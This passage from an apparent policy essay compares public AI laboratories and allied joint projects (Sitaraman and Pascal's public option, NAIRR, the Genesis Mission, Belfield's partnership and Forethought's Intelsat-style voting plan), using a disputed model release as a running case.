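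In China, regulators could delay the model's registration or quietly tell the developer to wait. They could do this within hours, without having to show anyone the intercepted messages. The developer would have little practical chance to object and would bear the loss if the fear proved groundless.

If the American government owned the developer, the dispute would be between two parts of the same administration. Managers with security clearances could read the messages, engineers could repeat the agency's demonstration, and the president could settle the matter quickly. But a manager who thought the decision wrong could only resign. The administration might also keep the model for its own intelligence services to use for breaking into networks, and the hospitals might never learn that it existed. Taxpayers would pay for a needless delay. If the model went on sale and intruders used it, the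 hospitals would have to seek compensation from the government, which is usually harder to sue than a company.

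## Public laboratories and allied joint projects

A government that wants different models from the ones companies make can build its own instead of directing or taking over a private developer. It might run a laboratory alongside the companies, as states run public universities alongside private ones, or pool money, chips and researchers with allies. Private developers would remain free to compete with a public laboratory, but the two most detailed plans for an allied project would eventually bring nearly all frontier training into that project.

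### The public option

Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal set out a detailed American plan for public AI in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, published in September 2024 by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group. They divide the AI supply chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. In a public option, the government owns and runs some of these layers while companies keep selling their own versions. Sitaraman and Pascal propose that the federal government build data centers, train models in them, organize public data for training, and hire many more technical staff.

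Proponents of public laboratories consider in-house staff critical. US agencies have contracted out technical work for years, often paying high rates for uneven results, such as the failed launch of HealthCare.gov. In-house experts could build systems and judge the quality of companies' offers.

One argument for a public option is that companies neglect unprofitable work. They have spent billions of dollars on choosing which videos and advertisements people see, and far less on improving veterans' benefits. The other argument is that a public option would make the government less dependent on private companies. Sitaraman and Pascal illustrate this dependence with Elon Musk's control of Starlink in Ukraine. A government with its own model could turn down a bad contract, and suppliers who knew this might offer better terms.

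### Rules borrowed from railroads

Sitaraman and Pascal would combine the public option with the kind of rules American law has long applied to utilities, where a few companies control something everyone else needs.

Structural separation stops the owner of essential infrastructure from also running the businesses that depend on it. The law once barred railroads from owning companies whose goods they carried, such as coal, because a railroad could overcharge rival coal companies or refuse to serve them. A similar law could separate AI chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers. Google rents computing to other developers and owns Google DeepMind, so it would have to give up one of these businesses. Amazon might have to sell its stake in Anthropic, depending on how much ownership the law allowed.

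Nondiscrimination rules require a company to serve all customers on the same terms. A cloud provider, for example, could not charge a startup more than it charged a favored developer. Sitaraman and Pascal would apply these rules to model developers too, which could conflict with safety. A strict rule might forbid Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos and OpenAI's limits on access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities. Legislators would need to exempt cautious releases, and regulators would have to check that developers did not use the exemption to reward good customers.

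Restrictions on foreign ownership have typically required American directors and mostly American shareholders. Sitaraman and Pascal would vary these restrictions according to how much each layer matters to national security.

Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and once worked on government supercomputers as a contractor, disputes the railroad comparison in *A critique of the call for public AI*. Lockwood points out that railroads and coal are each useful without the other, while an AI data center is useless without chips and a model to run. But this dependence seems to strengthen the case for separation, since a cloud provider can easily exploit a developer that cannot work without it. Lockwood's other objection is harder to answer. AI companies could move to countries without such rules, while a local electricity company cannot leave its customers.

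### Four approaches to public AI

Many governments have public AI projects. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) identifies four approaches, and many countries mix them.

| Approach | How it works | National case | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | The government obtains computing and models from companies for public use | United States: National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Support for more than 800 research projects by September 2026 |
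| Networked collaboration | The government pays, while universities and nonprofit institutes make the technical decisions | Canada: a network of AI research institutes | By May 2025, a base of trained researchers, and technical help for businesses and governments |
| State-corporate fusion | The state invests in companies and steers them | China: public venture capital and stakes in AI companies | By October 2026, an open-weight model six or seven months behind the best closed models at hacking |
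| Public options | The government builds and runs the resource itself | Japan: the ABCI computing system | By May 2025, computing open to researchers and companies, though small by private standards |

Private founders and engineers contributed much to the Chinese result, so it is weak evidence for state investment. The approaches overlap in the United Arab Emirates. Members of its royal families invest in AI companies while heading government agencies, which is state-corporate fusion, but the country also has Falcon, a publicly owned model for Arabic speakers.

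Outsourcing is the quickest approach because the companies already have the equipment, but it leaves the government dependent on them and teaches its staff the least. India's program obtained access to more than 18,000 chips from ten companies, which keep the chips and rent them out at a discount for an initial three years. Because the program turns to the cheapest bidders first, critics worry that researchers will get old chips.

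Networks and public options build more expertise, but only with steady funding over many years. They may also depend on a dominant supplier for hardware. Britain chose Intel chips for its Dawn supercomputer at Cambridge partly because Dawn's designers feared that Nvidia's software would lock them in. In a state-corporate system, outsiders struggle to tell whether an investment serves the public or the official who made it.

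### What the United States has built

NAIRR began in January 2024 as a pilot linking researchers with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive (2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF) says NAIRR has more than 25 private partners. Sitaraman and Pascal do not regard it as truly public, because the companies that dominate the industry contribute its computing power.

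In September 2026, NSF announced an operations center to turn the NAIRR pilot into a lasting program. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will run the center for $35 million over five years. The $7 million a year is for coordination, training and support, and would buy very little computing at the frontier. Senators reintroduced a bill this year to establish NAIRR formally, according to MeriTalk.

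The Energy Department's Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, and includes all 17 of the department's national laboratories. In July the department announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners. The first funding round gives 342 organizations access to a shared platform, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI enabled research*. In August the department announced a series of open-weight models for scientific research, starting with Genesis-Science-1.

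This is the closest the federal government has come to a general program of building models. It still relies on a private developer, Arcee. The department designed the series to help scientists rather than to replace Claude or GPT in every office.

### Whether a public laboratory could keep up

Lockwood thinks staffing would be the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff," but Lockwood dismisses this hope because leading developers pay far more than the government. To compete, an agency might have to pay researchers more than the president earns. Higher pay would not be enough, since ambitious people also want quick decisions and colleagues who perform well.

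Lockwood argued that training frontier models in parallel with the companies would cost too much even for a government, and the sums have grown since. In 2024, *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, published in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, cited an official estimate of $2.6 billion over six years for a full version of NAIRR. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every 24 days in the third quarter of 2026.

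A public laboratory would also face political risks. If Congress failed to pass a budget, a data center full of expensive chips might stand idle for weeks. In the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), the economist Jeremy Nighohossian predicts that legislators would fight over where to build the laboratory and that each administration would want a say in which newspapers the model trusted. Political influence over the model is the more serious danger, because a biased public model could reach millions of people with the government's authority behind it. Published training rules, independent oversight, and the continued existence of private models would help.

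Ball argued only that public research should keep pace, not necessarily lead, whereas most of these objections assume that a public laboratory must match the best private one. The gap in computing power was already wide when Ball wrote. Stanford had a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of that year. Ball also thought owning computers would cost much less in the long run than renting them from cloud companies.

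A laboratory that stayed some months behind the frontier would be much cheaper to run. It could start from open-weight models and would not need to own every layer of the technology. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023), Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that chips and cloud data centers can stay private. They accept that a public model might be worse and slower to improve, but think broader access would be worth it. They also reject buying a company's model, because the government would not learn how the company had trained it.

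A public laboratory could be useful even if its own model were mediocre, most clearly as a source of expertise. People who have trained a large model themselves are better at judging other people's models. CAISI, which depends on engineers lent by developers, could recruit from the laboratory, and the government would then depend less on the companies whose models it tests.

If a contractor withdrew, a public laboratory that trailed private developers could take over some work, such as sorting benefit claims or summarizing documents. A military that relied on the best available model for cyber defense would still need a private developer. Lockwood asked in 2024 whether a major technology company had ever withheld an important product over a political difference. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is now a partial example, although the government ended the relationship.

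Lockwood prefers a partnership model. The Energy Department and NSF have worked with contractors on supercomputers for decades without owning every part of the process. That experience supports the Genesis Mission's approach, but the government still needs staff who can tell when a partner is selling it the wrong thing.

### A partnership led by the United States

Allies might share the cost of frontier training if it became too expensive for one company or country. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a public-private partnership led by the United States. It would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries, such as France and the Netherlands. The participating companies could include chip suppliers, cloud providers, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

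Belfield's main comparison is the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share the costs and one company, Lockheed Martin, leads the work. The AI partnership would similarly hire private firms to help build its data centers and train its models. Allies would hear about decisions and comment on them, but the US government would probably have the final say. The project would grow in stages:

1. The members agree on a pilot and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
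2. They build a data center, train a frontier model, and give members access.
3. If the pilot works, they pay for a larger one, and repeat this every year or two.
4. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership, so private developers have to join or train smaller models.
5. The partnership lets rival countries verify some of what it is doing.

The arrangement depends on three other institutions. Each member would need domestic rules requiring companies to report large training runs and, eventually, to ask permission for them. An International AI Agency, modeled on the body that inspects nuclear facilities, would check that countries enforced these rules. A separate agreement would bar countries that did not comply from importing advanced chips. The rules and inspections are needed to prevent a company or country from training a dangerous model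 outside the partnership, and the chip agreement would give countries their main reason to accept inspection.

The United States still has no such domestic rules at the federal level. Belfield expected the whole structure to take years or decades.

The financial argument has also changed. Belfield thought that spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a single computing cluster would mean "betting the company." Amazon alone now expects to make $220 billion of capital investments in one year, though not all of it is for AI. The largest companies may therefore need allied funding less than Belfield expected, unless investors lose patience.

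Allies can still offer things that money cannot quickly replace. The Dutch company ASML makes essential machines for producing advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips. In principle, the Netherlands and Taiwan could withhold the machines and chips, or start a rival project, if Washington excluded them. Belfield doubts that they would go that far, partly because the Asian allies rely on the United States for their defense.

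Belfield scores private, national and allied projects on seven qualities and puts the allied one first on five, including safety and legitimacy. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgments, and the high safety score depends on allies being able to restrain the US government. If they can only comment or leave, they may stay silent to keep their access. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper that Belfield co-wrote, describes a stronger check, under which a joint project could pause before its next phase if any member had serious safety concerns.

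Secrecy would also hinder the project. Belfield would locate the data centers in the United States, where US security agencies would protect them. Staff might have to undergo intrusive background checks, work in windowless rooms and leave their phones outside, which Belfield concedes would slow research and drive some people away. Each additional ally also adds people who could leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen.

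### The Intelsat model

Allies could have a formal vote instead, as they did in Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries founded it in 1964. Members invested money and received profits, satellite service and access to the technology. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to develop it.

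The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. For some of them, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so after the 60 days they and the United States could pass these decisions over European objections. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

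The research group Forethought has since drafted a similar plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) presents the plan as unfinished. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more private developers and pay for much larger training runs than those companies could otherwise afford. Members would need the project's approval to train models using more than 10^27 operations elsewhere.

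Shareholders would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that followed the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

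The requirement that six founders agree matters because the United States could otherwise reach two-thirds of the votes without help. Companies could buy shares but would not get votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent, and the project counted only the other shares, the United States would hold 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 percent. The draft treaty attached to the plan mentions only the two-thirds share of votes and omits the founders' agreement, so a government that adopted the text as written might give its allies no real veto.

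Forethought also proposes physical safeguards in case the US government tried to take over the project. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founding country would hold part of the encrypted model and have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. These measures would protect allies better than a promise of consultation, but they would also let one hostile or careless government interrupt everyone's work.

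Intelsat was set up quickly for a treaty-based project. Its founders signed an interim agreement two years after Congress passed the necessary law, and the network covered every continent by 1969, five years later. Frontier developers replace their best models within months, so if a joint AI project took as long, several generations of private models would be outside its control. Governments also started from a stronger position in the 1960s. The US government had developed much of the early satellite technology and owned all the American rockets, while private companies now own most of the AI chips and employ most of the experts.

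### The disputed release with a public or joint laboratory

In the disputed-release case, a public laboratory would give the security agency a second opinion but no power to stop the private developer's launch. Its researchers could repeat the demonstration and estimate how much the model would help intruders in practice. If a public model was good enough, they could also use it to look for weak points at the hospitals and power companies. Researchers with security clearances could read the intercepted messages, and their jobs would not depend on the developer.

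If the public laboratory had built the disputed model, the government could delay the launch by an internal decision. Officials who had promised an open-weight release might be reluctant to postpone it.

In Belfield's partnership, the United States would decide after consulting its allies, whose hospitals might face the same danger. It could share the intercepted messages most easily with Britain, Canada and Australia, with which it already exchanges sensitive intelligence. Japan or the Netherlands might have to give an opinion based only on a summary.

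Under Forethought's voting rule, the model could not be released without the support of six founders and two-thirds of the votes. The United States alone, or any four founders together, could block the release. The companies that trained the model would have no vote. Two weeks might not be long enough for nine governments to agree on what the evidence meant. If a needless delay cost the project $1 billion, the United States would bear $520 million of the loss and the other shareholders the rest. If the founders approved the release and intruders attacked the hospitals, the victims might have nobody to sue, because international organizations often have immunity in national courts.
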